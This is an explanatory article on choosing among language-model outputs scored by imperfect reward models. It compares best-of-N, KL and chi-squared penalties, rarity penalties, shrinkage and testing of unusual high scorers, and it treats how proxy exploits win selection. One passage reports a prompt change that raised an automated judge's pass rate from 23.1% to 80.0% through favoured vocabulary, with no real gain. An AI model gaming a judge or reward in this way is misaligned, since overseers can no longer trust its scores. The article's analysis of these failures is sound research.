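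Adding this penalty to best-of-N may have little effect. Best-of-N makes an output at most N times as likely, so its KL divergence can't exceed the natural logarithm of N, or about 6.2 for 512 draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* gives a similar explanation for the limited gains from an earlier KL-based version of best-of-N.

### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*. For each output, one divides the new probability by the base probability, subtracts one and squares the result. The divergence is half the average of these squares over the base distribution. Squaring makes it very expensive to raise any output's probability by a large factor. The best distribution now gives each output a probability of

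base probability × max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where λ is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs that score below λ never appear. Above λ, the multiplier rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under the KL penalty it rises exponentially.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose half of a model's ordinary outputs score 0.45, half score 0.55, and a one-in-a-million exploit scores 1. We can make each rule equally selective among ordinary outputs by setting it so that nine out of ten of the ordinary outputs it picks score 0.55.

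| Rule | Increase in the exploit's probability | Chance of picking the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer (q = 56%) | 1.8 times | 1.8 in a million |
| Chi-squared (β = 0.0625) | 9 times | 9 in a million |
| KL (β = 0.0455) | about 34,000 times | about 3.4% |

If the exploit scored 2 instead of 1, the quantilizer would pick it no more often than before, the chi-squared rule would pick it 25 times in a million, and the KL rule would pick it almost every time. The KL rule is weakest when proxy errors are heavy-tailed, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that the KL penalty then gives no protection.

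Under all three rules, the multiplier depends only on the score. If a rare output and a common one have the same score, selection raises or lowers both by the same factor, so the rare one stays just as rare relative to the common one. Huang and colleagues call their method InferenceTimePessimism, but it doesn't estimate the uncertainty of individual outputs. It assumes that the scorer is accurate on average over the base distribution, and an error on an output with a low base probability barely affects that average.

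Their guarantee makes this precise. Let ε² be the average squared proxy error over the base distribution. Take some better way of answering as a reference, and let C be the average, over the reference's outputs, of the reference probability divided by the base probability. If the reference picks evenly from the best 1% of the base distribution, C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable β and enough draws, the chi-squared rule's average true value falls short of the reference's by at most a constant times

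√(C × ε²)

They also prove that no method with only this information about the scorer can guarantee a shortfall more than a constant factor smaller than this one.

The corresponding bound for best-of-N includes the term √(N × ε²). This term grows with the number of draws because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely, which can make the average squared error up to N times as large. Too few draws are also bad, because the good answers may not appear. Even with the best N, the bound on the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3) as the scorer improves, compared with ε for the chi-squared rule.

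Suppose scores and true values run from 0 to 1, and the scorer is perfect except that it gives a worthless exploit a score of 1. The exploit has a base probability of one in 10,000, so the average squared error is only 0.0001. If no other output scores as high, best-of-10,000 picks the exploit about 63% of the time. With C at 100, the theoretically recommended β for the chi-squared rule is about 0.001. The rule can then raise the exploit's probability by a factor of at most about 1,000, to about 10%, however many outputs the developer draws.

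The guarantee has two practical limits. First, the right β depends on C and ε², which developers seldom know. Second, the guarantee can't show whether the rule will find a brilliant answer as rare as the exploit. For a reference that always gives one particular answer, C is one divided by that answer's base probability. If the answer is that rare, C is 10,000 and the bound on the shortfall is 1, the whole length of the scale.

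Huang and colleagues tested their rule on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark), harder mathematics problems, and college-level multiple-choice questions. They allowed up to 8,192 draws per question and used four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, relative to a single draw, for Mistral-7B, a small open language model. It lists the reward models in order of size.

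| Reward model | Chi-squared rule | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4.2% | −12.1% |
| Gemma-RM | +25.4% | +22.5% |
| Llama-RM | +57.3% | +58.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +53.2% | +63.7% |

The chi-squared rule prevented a large loss with the smallest reward model and gave up a large gain with the biggest one. The comparison also favours the rule, because the table shows it at its best value of β while N is fixed at 8,192. When N is also set well, Huang and colleagues find that the rule and best-of-N perform about equally. They suspect this is because every answer in these tests is either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-N will do nearly as well as any method can in that case. They expect a clearer advantage for the rule on tasks such as judging whole proofs, but they didn't test any.

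### Penalising each output's own uncertainty

The rules above would treat two outputs alike if they were equally rare and had equal scores, even if one score was based on good evidence and the other on none. Pessimism in the stricter sense ranks outputs by a low-end estimate of their value. To do this, a developer needs to know how uncertain each score is, which an ordinary reward model doesn't show.

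Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose using a reward model that gives a probability distribution over possible scores r. Their pessimistic score for an output is

−β log E[exp(−r / β)]

where E means the average over that distribution. If the distribution is normal, the formula reduces to the average score minus its variance divided by 2β, so a more uncertain score loses more. A very large β gives the plain average, and a β close to zero gives the worst case.

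The formula also covers existing rules for combining several reward models. Suppose three reward models all score one answer 1, and score another 3, 3 and −1. The second answer ranks higher if we average the scores (1.67 against 1). It ranks lower if we take the lowest score (−1 against 1) or use the formula with β = 1 (0.06 against 1).

Pessimism lowers every uncertain score, including those that are already low, whereas shrinkage raises scores that are below average. A pessimistic score is therefore not meant to be the best estimate of an output's value. A developer who uses pessimism has decided that choosing an overrated output is worse than missing an underrated one.

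### A network that learns what is typical

Training several reward models takes a lot of compute. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a method, called *caution*, that needs only one. It adapts an idea from reinforcement learning, where researchers encourage an agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations that a second network predicts badly. Bad predictions suggest that the situation is new. Caution uses the same prediction errors as a penalty, lowering the scores of outputs that seem unusual.

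The second network, the *predictor*, learns to reproduce part of what happens inside the reward model. When a reward model reads an answer, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called features. The researchers freeze the reward model, have the language model answer a set of practice questions, and train the predictor to output the features that the reward model's tenth layer produces for those answers. This step needs questions but no human judgements of the answers.

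The predictor should become accurate on answers like the ones it has practised on and stay inaccurate on others. When the system has to choose among N new answers, it calculates each answer's prediction error, which is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. It then selects the answer with the highest

score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

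The method is meant to measure uncertainty, but the predictor learns how the reward model represents the language model's typical answers, not where the reward model's scores are wrong. A large prediction error therefore suggests that an answer is rare, and it indicates a scoring error only if rare answers tend to be scored wrongly. But the method does offer a way to group outputs into kinds. It treats answers as similar if the reward model represents them similarly, and the reward model may well make similar errors on those answers.

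The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to produce between 1 and 512 answers per question. Their main reward model was OASST, from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K's practice questions, then tested it on new GSM8K questions, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500), and difficult reasoning tasks from other areas (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the best result at any N in brackets.

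| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 81.1 (82.6) | 80.3 (81.3) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.9 (13.6) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 11.0 (18.5) | 22.1 (22.9) |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. Using the reward model alone and stopping at the best N would have achieved most of this gain, with an accuracy of 79.3%. The penalty's best result is 3.3 points higher than that. The paper's headline figure, a 15.5% boost, is a relative gain and compares the penalty's best result at any N with the reward model's result at N = 512. The paper also describes accuracy with the penalty as rising steadily with N, although the table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. Still, a developer often can't tell in advance which N is best, and with the penalty, a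 bad choice of N lowered accuracy much less.

On the other two tests, the penalty did best when used without the reward model. Part of the gain there must come from giving a misleading scorer less influence, but that can't be the whole explanation. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at about 17%. A single draw can't do better than that, because all three methods return the same answer when there is only one to choose from. Choosing the most typical of 512 answers was right 22% of the time, so how typical an answer looked was itself evidence of its quality.

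The researchers also tried a predictor that learned the features of a network with random weights instead of those of the reward model. They varied the weight on the penalty from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone). At a weight of 0.8, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.0% with reward-model features and 74.9% with random ones, compared with 71.2% for the reward model alone in this experiment. With random features, the highest accuracy across all N was slightly lower than without a penalty. The penalty therefore worked much better when it targeted answers that were unusual in respects the reward model responds to than when it targeted answers that were unusual in arbitrary respects.

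A more accurate predictor didn't produce a better penalty. The predictors that copied the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of the simpler ones, but at N = 512 they gave accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler ones. The researchers' explanation is that a very good predictor also reproduces the features of unusual answers. If so, prediction error depends on the predictor's limitations as well as on how familiar an answer is, and someone has to find a predictor limited enough to make larger errors on unusual answers.

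### Familiar format and the missing test

Much of caution's success may come from favouring answers in the expected format. The instructions asked the model to solve each problem step by step and put the final number after four hash signs. For one question about laundry, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong, and not in this format. Caution moved it down to 996th place. For a question about pets, caution ranked first a short, correct answer in the right format that the reward model had ranked 976th. The researchers say that most answers to easier problems contain the right number, and that the penalty used alone at least removes the badly formatted ones.

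The BigBench-Hard results also suggest that format matters. Many of its tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so random guessing would score far above 1.7%. The reward model may have been selecting long responses in which the grading program couldn't find a final answer. If so, the penalty restored a format the program could read, which is useful but has little to do with whether unusual reasoning is bad.

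These tasks also have routine correct answers. A grade-school word problem has one right number and a few standard ways to reach it, and a competent model's typical answer is usually correct. A rule that prefers typical answers therefore risks little accuracy on GSM8K. The study reports overall accuracy but not how often the penalty rejected a correct answer because its method was unusual, so it doesn't test whether good novel answers still get chosen.

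The paper's theoretical result doesn't settle this either. The paper proves that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting where outputs are lists of numbers, and where true value and proxy score are both weighted sums of those numbers. True value depends only on an output's familiar features, so anything the unfamiliar features contribute to the proxy score is error. The researchers say the setting isn't realistic. But the assumption that unfamiliar features never affect true value determines in advance whether to distrust rare outputs, since it means an output can't be good in an unfamiliar way.

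### Are distribution-level rules too conservative?

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticises the chi-squared rule as too conservative in practice. According to the paper, the rule penalises all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them, and so keeps developers from selecting better answers that are only slightly unusual. Adam Block is an author of both papers, which gives the criticism some weight. The chi-squared guarantee has to hold for the worst possible pattern of errors with a given average size, including one in which all the error falls on the outputs the rule favours most. Real reward models may make more predictable errors, such as overrating long answers, and a penalty set separately for each output can in principle take advantage of this.

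Huang and colleagues' own results partly support the criticism, since the rule lost about ten points of relative improvement on Mistral-7B with the largest reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* also compares the two methods on GSM8K and reports that caution limited the decline at large N better. The combination was about as stable as caution alone.

Caution may not penalize unusual answers any less. The researchers scaled scores and prediction errors to have a standard deviation of one. The best results on GSM8K came with a penalty weight of 0.8, which presumably leaves 0.2 for the score, since a weight of 1 means that only the penalty counts. An answer whose prediction error is one standard deviation larger than another's would then need a score four standard deviations higher to beat it.

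## The view that error, not rarity, should be discounted

The caution method marks down unusual answers because their scores might be inflated. If inflated scores are the real worry, a developer could estimate the likely error in each score, correct for it, and ignore rarity. Rarity would then matter only as a clue to which scores are unreliable, and only while no better clue was available.

### When rarity is evidence of error

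Suppose that a set of outputs have equally high scores, and that each is either good or an error, meaning that the scorer badly overrates it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a rare one is an error are

odds of error overall × (share of errors that are rare / share of good outputs that are rare)

Rarity is evidence of error only if the fraction in brackets is above one, which means that, among high-scoring outputs, a larger share of the errors than of the good outputs must be rare. If the two shares are equal, the developer can't infer from an output's rarity whether it is an error.

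In an invented example, 100 outputs share the top score. Sixty are good and 40 are errors.

| | Rare | Common | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Errors | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Chance of error | 73% | 14% | 40% |

Here 80% of errors are rare, compared with 20% of good outputs, so learning that an output is rare multiplies the odds of error by four. This raises the chance of error from 40% to 73%. If the output is common, the chance falls from 40% to 14%.

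Even if rare outputs are usually bad, rare high scorers may not be, and only the high scorers matter here. Most unusual programs don't work, but a test suite that fails nearly all the broken ones keeps them out of the top group, and the unusual programs that remain may be good.

If only 4 of the 40 errors were rare, a rare output would be an error 25% of the time and a common one 43% of the time. This could happen if the scorer mainly erred by overrating something the model does constantly, such as padding its answers. A rarity penalty would then make errors more likely to be selected.

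### What rarity adds to a direct measure of error

Suppose the developer in the first example also has a panel of separately trained reward models. Their scores conflict on 50 of the 100 outputs, including all 40 errors.

| | Rare | Common |
|---|---|---|
| Panel disagrees | 40, of which 32 are errors | 10, of which 8 are errors |
| Panel agrees | 4, no errors | 46, no errors |

When the panel disagrees about an output, the chance that it is an error is 80%, whether the output is rare or common. None of the outputs the panel agrees on are errors. Rarity was therefore strong evidence of error before the developer consulted the panel, but it provides no further evidence afterwards. Keeping only the outputs the panel agrees on gives the developer 50 good ones, four of them rare, while discarding everything rare leaves 48 good outputs and 8 errors.

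Real panels miss some errors. If the reward models learned from the same data, they might all make the same mistake about four of the rare errors. The panel would then agree on eight rare outputs, half of them errors, and on 46 common ones, still none of them errors. Rarity would again help predict error, but only because the panel missed those four. A developer can test for this by checking a sample of the outputs that the panel agrees on and comparing the error rates of the rare and common ones.

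### When the commonest output is the overrated one

Scorers can also overrate ordinary outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a made-up numerical example with five possible outputs and two alternative proxy scores. The paper presents a framework and reports no new experiments on language models.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
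| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A greatly overrates the two rarest outputs. Proxy B is accurate or nearly accurate on every output except a, the most common one, which is worthless but gets the highest score.

Wahi compares best-of-N, a KL penalty, and a stand-in for a limited change to the model's prompt. The stand-in can shift the probabilities only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. The next table gives the average true value of the selected outputs. Its quantilizer row and some of the other figures come from applying the same formulas to Wahi's numbers.

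| Method | With proxy A | With proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw, no selection | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| KL penalty (β = 0.05) | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 20% quantilizer | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Limited prompt change | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The results with proxy A fit the case for distrusting rare outputs. Moderate selection helps and too many draws do harm, as in Gans's example. Methods that limit selection work well, and the quantilizer does best. With proxy B, every method does worse than a single draw, including those that limit selection.

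Staying close to the base distribution doesn't help with proxy B because the worthless output, a, is already close to it. A model that always produces a has a KL divergence of only 0.69 from the base distribution, while one that always produces c, the best output, has a divergence of 1.83. A limit of 1 would therefore allow the model to produce a every time, but not c. A rarity penalty can't help either, because a has both the highest score and the highest base probability, so any deduction for rarity increases its lead over c.

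In a second example from Wahi, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1, so the average overstatement is about 0.33. Raising the first output's probability to 70% and splitting the rest equally moves the distribution 0.28 away from the base and cuts the overstatement to 0.15. Raising the second output's probability to 40%, taking the difference from the third, moves the distribution only 0.013 away but increases the overstatement to 0.40.

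Wahi does give a guarantee for small moves. If all proxy errors lie within a range of width M, moving a KL distance of d from the base distribution changes the average proxy error by at most

M × √(d / 2)

This limits only the change, and with proxy B the average error is already 0.44 before any selection.

A developer would be more likely to notice the fault in proxy B, though. Across the base distribution, the correlation with true value is 0.93 for proxy A and −0.43 for proxy B, so anyone who checked a few dozen ordinary samples would probably accept A and reject B. If developers find and fix errors on common outputs first, the remaining errors will mostly be on rare outputs, and rarity becomes a better clue to error.

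Checks don't catch every common error, however. Wahi reports that in one production system, a change to a prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Because the prompt also applied to later inputs, the overrated wording would have become normal for the system, and a measure of rarity based on the new outputs would not have flagged it.

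### Correcting each score for its likely error

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to rank options by their *posterior means*, without reference to rarity. They call this approach "disciplined skepticism". The analyst first specifies a *prior*, which is a distribution of the true values the options might have, and describes how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines these with the estimates to give a new distribution for each option's true value. The posterior mean is the average of that new distribution. With normal distributions, it is the shrunken estimate described earlier.

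If the prior and the description of accuracy are right, the winner is no longer overestimated. A posterior mean of 2 means that options with the same evidence are worth 2 on average. The analyst picks the winner using only evidence that the calculation has already taken into account, so knowing that it won doesn't change the estimate. In the earlier example where noise and true value had equal variances, the winner of a million draws scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4 on average. The formula gives the same estimate, half the score, for any output that scores 6.9, however many others the developer looked at.

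One way to get a prior is to use a *hierarchical prior*, which treats the average and spread of the true values as unknown and estimates them from the whole set of options. Suppose a thousand outputs have scores with a variance of 1.25, and the developer knows that the noise has a variance of 1. Real differences must then account for about 0.25 of the variance, so the best estimate of each output's true value is only about a fifth as far from the average as its score. Gelman notes that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently used the same kind of analysis in a 2007 paper on decision trees with many two-way choices.

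If the prior is wrong, the posterior mean may still overestimate the winner's value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that analysts' priors are usually wider than the true distribution, because they reflect the analysts' ignorance, so some of the bias remains. Suppose true values and noise both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the developer assumes that true values have a variance of 4. An output that scores 4 then gets a posterior mean of 3.2, which is closer than the raw score to its expected value of 2 but still too high.

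### Shrinkage in online experiments

Meta has tried this kind of correction on its online experiments, which compare users who see a product change with users who don't. It launches the changes that perform well in these tests, so their estimated effects tend to be too high, for the same reason that a best-of-N winner's score is inflated.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, set the prior average to zero and estimate the typical spread of effects from past experiments. They shrink each new estimate according to its own standard error. They also make an adjustment for the size of the estimate. If τ is the variance of effects learned from past experiments, they replace it in the shrinkage formula with

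(estimate² + τ) / 4

The adjustment shrinks very large estimates much less than ordinary shrinkage does. If τ and the noise variance are both 1, ordinary shrinkage turns an estimate of 1 into 0.5 and an estimate of 10 into 5. The adjusted rule turns them into about 0.33 and 9.6.

The researchers tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. They compared each estimate from the first run with the result of the second.

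| Estimate | Average error (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Face value | 1.280 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 |
| Adjusted shrinkage | 1.012 |

Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and the adjusted rule by 21%. The second runs were noisy too, so even perfect knowledge of the true effects would have left some error. The comparison measures how accurate the estimates were, but not whether Meta would have launched better changes.

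In simulations, ordinary shrinkage removed the selection bias completely when the prior was right. It did worse when the true average was far from zero. When the true effects had tails much heavier than the prior's, it could be less accurate than the face-value estimates, because it lowered the estimates for real successes. The adjusted rule did better in both cases.

A reward model is a harder case than an online experiment. Meta assigns participants to the two groups at random, so an estimate's standard error is a good guide to its likely error. A reward model's scores come with no comparable measure. The adjusted rule barely discounts extreme estimates, so it would do badly on a scorer that occasionally makes enormous errors.

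### Counting the same doubt twice

If a developer has already shrunk a rare output's score to account for its larger noise, and the resulting posterior mean is right, subtracting a rarity penalty as well corrects for the same uncertainty twice.

Suppose true values have an average of zero and a variance of 1. The noise in the score has a variance of 1 for a familiar output and 3 for a rare one, so the developer should multiply the familiar output's score by one-half and the rare one's by one-quarter. If the familiar output scores 2.5 and the rare one scores 6, their posterior means are 1.25 and 1.5. The rare output is the better choice even after the developer has discounted three-quarters of its score. A further rarity penalty of 0.5 would reduce its estimate to 1.0, so the developer would choose the familiar output and lose an average of 0.25 in true value.

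Mudd and colleagues prove a related result about selection. If each candidate has its own true effect, drawn from the prior, and researchers keep the candidates that measure well, the posterior needs no further adjustment for the selection. Mudd and colleagues contrast this with testing a single change many times and estimating its effect from only the successful tests, which does need an adjustment. Best-of-N with one score per output resembles the first case, while scoring one answer twenty times with an inconsistent judge and keeping only the highest score resembles the second. The right correction does not depend on how rare the output is in either case.

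An extra penalty can still make sense for a risk-averse developer. In the example above, the rare output has the higher posterior mean, but its true value is more uncertain. It has about a 0.19% chance of being worth less than −1, versus about 0.07% for the familiar output. If values that low would be very harmful, the developer might reasonably give up 0.25 on average to make them less likely. The penalty should then depend on how uncertain the value is, as it does in pessimistic scoring, and a familiar output with an equally uncertain value should get the same penalty.

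Another good reason is error that the calculation leaves out. Perhaps the developer estimated the noise in rare outputs from a few easy examples and suspects that the true variance is 5, not 3. Changing the variance would be more accurate than subtracting a fixed penalty. Raising it to 5 lowers the posterior mean of a rare output from 1.5 to 1.0 if the output scores 6, but only from 0.5 to 0.33 if it scores 2. A fixed penalty of 0.5 would be right for the first output but three times the right size for the second.

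If rare outputs are worse on average for a particular task, they should have a lower prior mean. The posterior mean then already includes the penalty for rarity, and a developer who subtracts it again counts it twice.

### Mistakes in the correction

Yudkowsky objects that Smith and Winkler's remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of the noise. If either contains a large mistake somewhere, a wide search will tend to find it.

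Suppose true values again have a variance of 1, and the developer believes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for every output, but it is actually 3 for 1% of them. With ten draws, the highest-scoring output comes from that 1% only about 3% of the time. With ten thousand draws, this rises to about 98%. The top output then typically scores about 8, so the developer expects its true value to be about 4, but the true value of such outputs averages only about 0.8. A developer who knew each output's noise level would have picked one with a true value of about 2.7.

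The objection applies to most rarity penalties too. A penalty depends on an estimate of how rare each output is, and a wide search will find bad outputs that the estimate wrongly treats as typical. Yudkowsky similarly says that when a system keeps to familiar strategies, a search may exploit flaws in how "familiar" is defined. In the example, a rarity penalty helps only if the misjudged 1% are mostly rare kinds of output.

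Quantilizers are less exposed because they don't need to estimate error or rarity, and their cap holds however badly anyone misjudges the noise. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a better argument for limiting the search than for discounting rare outputs. A limited search still does badly with Wahi's proxy B.

Developers can also check whether their assumptions fit the scores by simulating data from them and comparing it with the real data, as Mudd and colleagues recommend. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for every output, fewer than one in ten thousand searches of ten thousand outputs would produce a top score of 8 or more. A developer who saw a score of 8 should conclude that the model of the noise is wrong. One fix is to treat the noise level as unknown, which makes extreme scores much less impressive.

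These checks can't find an error that every part of the system shares. In an example from Yudkowsky, developers define human values for an AI system as whatever a certain procedure would extract from human brains. While the system has little information about brains, it is uncertain what the procedure would conclude, and it defers when people object. Later it scans a brain and finds that, by the procedure's standard, people want heroin. The scan removes the system's uncertainty, but the procedure was wrong from the start.

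One response is to assume much more uncertainty than the evidence supports. Yudkowsky replies that assuming enough uncertainty to cover every such case might stop the system from ever acting. Discounting rare outputs doesn't solve the problem in general either, because a shared error can affect ordinary outputs as easily as unusual ones.

### When nobody has a good prior

In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler), disagrees in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019). He accepts that the method may work very well for organisations with many past estimates and precise measurements of the outcomes. But most charitable programmes have no such record, and some causes are too new to have one.

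Chris Smith calls the remedy a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something people don't have. Smith writes that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". He imagines asking several atheists for the probability that an all-powerful god exists and getting answers of 10%, 1% and 0.001%. All of these are low, but using them in a formula would lead to very different decisions.

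Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, had suggested using intuition in place of a prior where data were missing. He thought people could rarely make the adjustment with an explicit calculation. Chris Smith finds this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation. He thinks Karnofsky's approach is sensible but is just ordinary critical thinking. Smith instead recommends preferring options that look good under several different models, testing the models, and learning more about the subject. In a later comment, he clarified that he considers Bayesian methods technically correct but of limited use where people can't put precise numbers on what matters.

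One reply is that leaving out the prior doesn't avoid the problem, because ranking outputs by raw score gives the same order as using a prior so wide that any true value is about equally plausible. For most tasks this is a worse assumption than a rough guess at the prior, since it treats an output with a score of 100 as probably worth about 100.

A rough prior may also be enough to settle the choice. In the earlier comparison, a familiar output scores 3 and a rare one scores 6, with noise variances of 1 and 9 and a prior average of zero. The familiar output has the higher posterior mean as long as true values have a variance below 7, which is a standard deviation of about 2.6. The developer only needs to know whether the spread is below that. If that is unclear, or if a different prior average would reverse the choice, then Chris Smith's objection is a strong one.

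The objection is weaker for many language-model tasks than for charities. A developer working on school mathematics can generate thousands of answers, check them against the known solutions, and learn how much quality varies and how far the scores are off. The objection is stronger for tasks such as proposing research projects, where it can take years to find out what an idea was worth.

Even on tasks that are easy to check, there is little evidence about rare outputs. If a developer randomly samples and checks ten thousand answers, a kind with a base probability of 2% will appear about 200 times, which is enough for a fair estimate of its noise, but a kind with a base probability of one in ten thousand will appear about once. The developer's estimate of the rarer kind's noise is then little better than a guess, and so is the size of any rarity penalty.

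## The view that unusual high scorers should be tested

A developer who doesn't know how noisy a rare output's score is can often check the output instead of guessing. A programmer can run an unusual program on new inputs, and a mathematician can read an unusual proof. On this view, a high score backed by little evidence is a reason to gather more evidence before using the output or throwing it away.

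### The same uncertainty with opposite signs

Suppose the developer estimates an output's value at μ, with a standard deviation of σ. If they have to choose now and will learn nothing more, they can guard against overrated outputs by ranking each one by its *lower confidence bound*:

μ − kσ

Here k sets the degree of caution, and the rule is a simple form of pessimism. If they can try outputs and learn from the results, they may do better to rank each one by its *upper confidence bound*:

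μ + kσ

A familiar output might have an estimate of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and an unusual one an estimate of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 3. The lower bounds, one standard deviation below the estimates, are 4 and 1.5, so a cautious developer uses the familiar output. The upper bounds, one standard deviation above, are 6 and 7.5, so a developer who is free to experiment tries the unusual one first.

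The sign changes because the developer may never try an underrated output, and then nothing corrects its estimate. If they try an overrated one, the poor result lowers its estimate, and the loss is limited to the trial. When there is only one choice to make, the developer learns from a bad result too late to use the information.

Researchers study this trade-off in *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and must decide which to play next. One standard rule, UCB1, is for payouts between 0 and 1. The gambler plays the machine with the highest

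average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of plays on all machines and n is the number on that machine. Suppose one machine has averaged 0.70 over 900 plays and another 0.50 over 100 plays. Their totals are 0.82 and 0.87, so the gambler plays the second machine despite its worse record. If its average stays at 0.50, its bonus shrinks with each play, and after 33 more plays the gambler returns to the first machine. Subtracting the bonuses would give 0.58 and 0.13, and the gambler would simply have stayed with the first machine.

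Curiosity bonuses follow the same logic. An exploring agent maximises its reward plus λ times the prediction error, whereas the caution method subtracts that term. *Bayesian optimisation* does the same when each trial is expensive, as in testing recipes for an alloy. A statistical model estimates μ and σ for every untested option, and the researcher tests the option with the highest upper bound, updates the model and repeats.

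The μ in these formulas should be the shrunken estimate, not the raw score. In the earlier comparison of a familiar output scoring 3 with a rare one scoring 6, the expected values were 1.5 and 0.6, with remaining standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.95. The rare output's score is very noisy, but its true value is much less uncertain, because few outputs in this population are worth more than 2 or 3. The rare output has the higher upper bound only if k is above about 3.7, so an exploration bonus doesn't always favour the rare high scorer.

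### What a check is worth

Confidence bounds are rules of thumb. A developer can decide more directly whether to run a check by calculating the *value of information*, which is how much better their choice will be, on average, with the check's result than without it. The check is worth running if this value is more than its cost, and it has no value if no possible result would change the choice.

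Suppose the developer in the last example can learn the exact true value of one output before choosing. Without a check, they would take the familiar output, with its expected value of 1.5. If they check the rare one, they will switch only if it turns out to be worth more than 1.5, which has a probability of about 17%. Their average gain is

(μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

where b is the expected value of the alternative, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. In Bayesian optimisation, this quantity goes by the name *expected improvement*. With μ = 0.6, σ = 0.95 and b = 1.5, it comes to about 0.087.

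Checking the familiar output instead would be worth only about 0.034, since the developer would change their mind only if that output turned out to be worth less than 0.6. The rare output is therefore the better one to check, even though it is the worse one to use. An upper confidence bound with k = 1 would rank the familiar output first, because it is designed for long series of trials in which the reward from every trial counts.

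### How much a passed check proves

Checks are imperfect in practice. In an invented example, 1,100 unusual outputs have very high scores, but 100 are real finds and 1,000 are scoring errors. A check passes 90% of the real finds and 5% of the errors.

| | Real finds left | Errors left | Chance of a real find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| After one pass | 90 | 50 | 64% |
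| After a second, independent pass | 81 | 2.5 | 97% |
| After a second pass with the same blind spots | 90 | 50 | 64% |

Each independent pass multiplies the odds of a real find by 90/5, or 18. Checks are independent if an error that passes one is no more likely than any other error to pass the next. Reward models that share training data may not be independent. Most pairs of checks probably fall between the two extremes in the table. If a fifth of the errors that pass the first check also pass the second, while real finds still pass 90% of the time, the chance of a real find rises to 89%.

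Rarity affects only the starting odds. If there were a thousand errors for each real find, passing one test would raise the chance of a real find to 2%, passing two independent tests to 24%, and passing three to 85%. A developer who thinks a rare high scorer is very likely to be a mistake needs more or better tests, but doesn't have to reject it untested.

Throwing out everything unusual would lose all 100 real finds, whereas two independent checks lose 19. The developer would run 1,240 checks in all, or about 15 for each confirmed find. The second round removes 47.5 errors but loses 9 real finds. If checks take few resources, the second round is worthwhile whenever using an error does more than about a fifth as much harm as a real find does good.

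### Mathematics as a favourable case

Mathematicians may spend years looking for an object that a computer can check in minutes. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes acceptance by a reliable evaluator as strong grounds for believing a result, but notes that only some fields, such as algorithms, proofs and code, have such evaluators.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, relies on this kind of check. A language model rewrites programs, a user-supplied scorer runs each program and grades what it produces, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36, and fell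 short on the rest.

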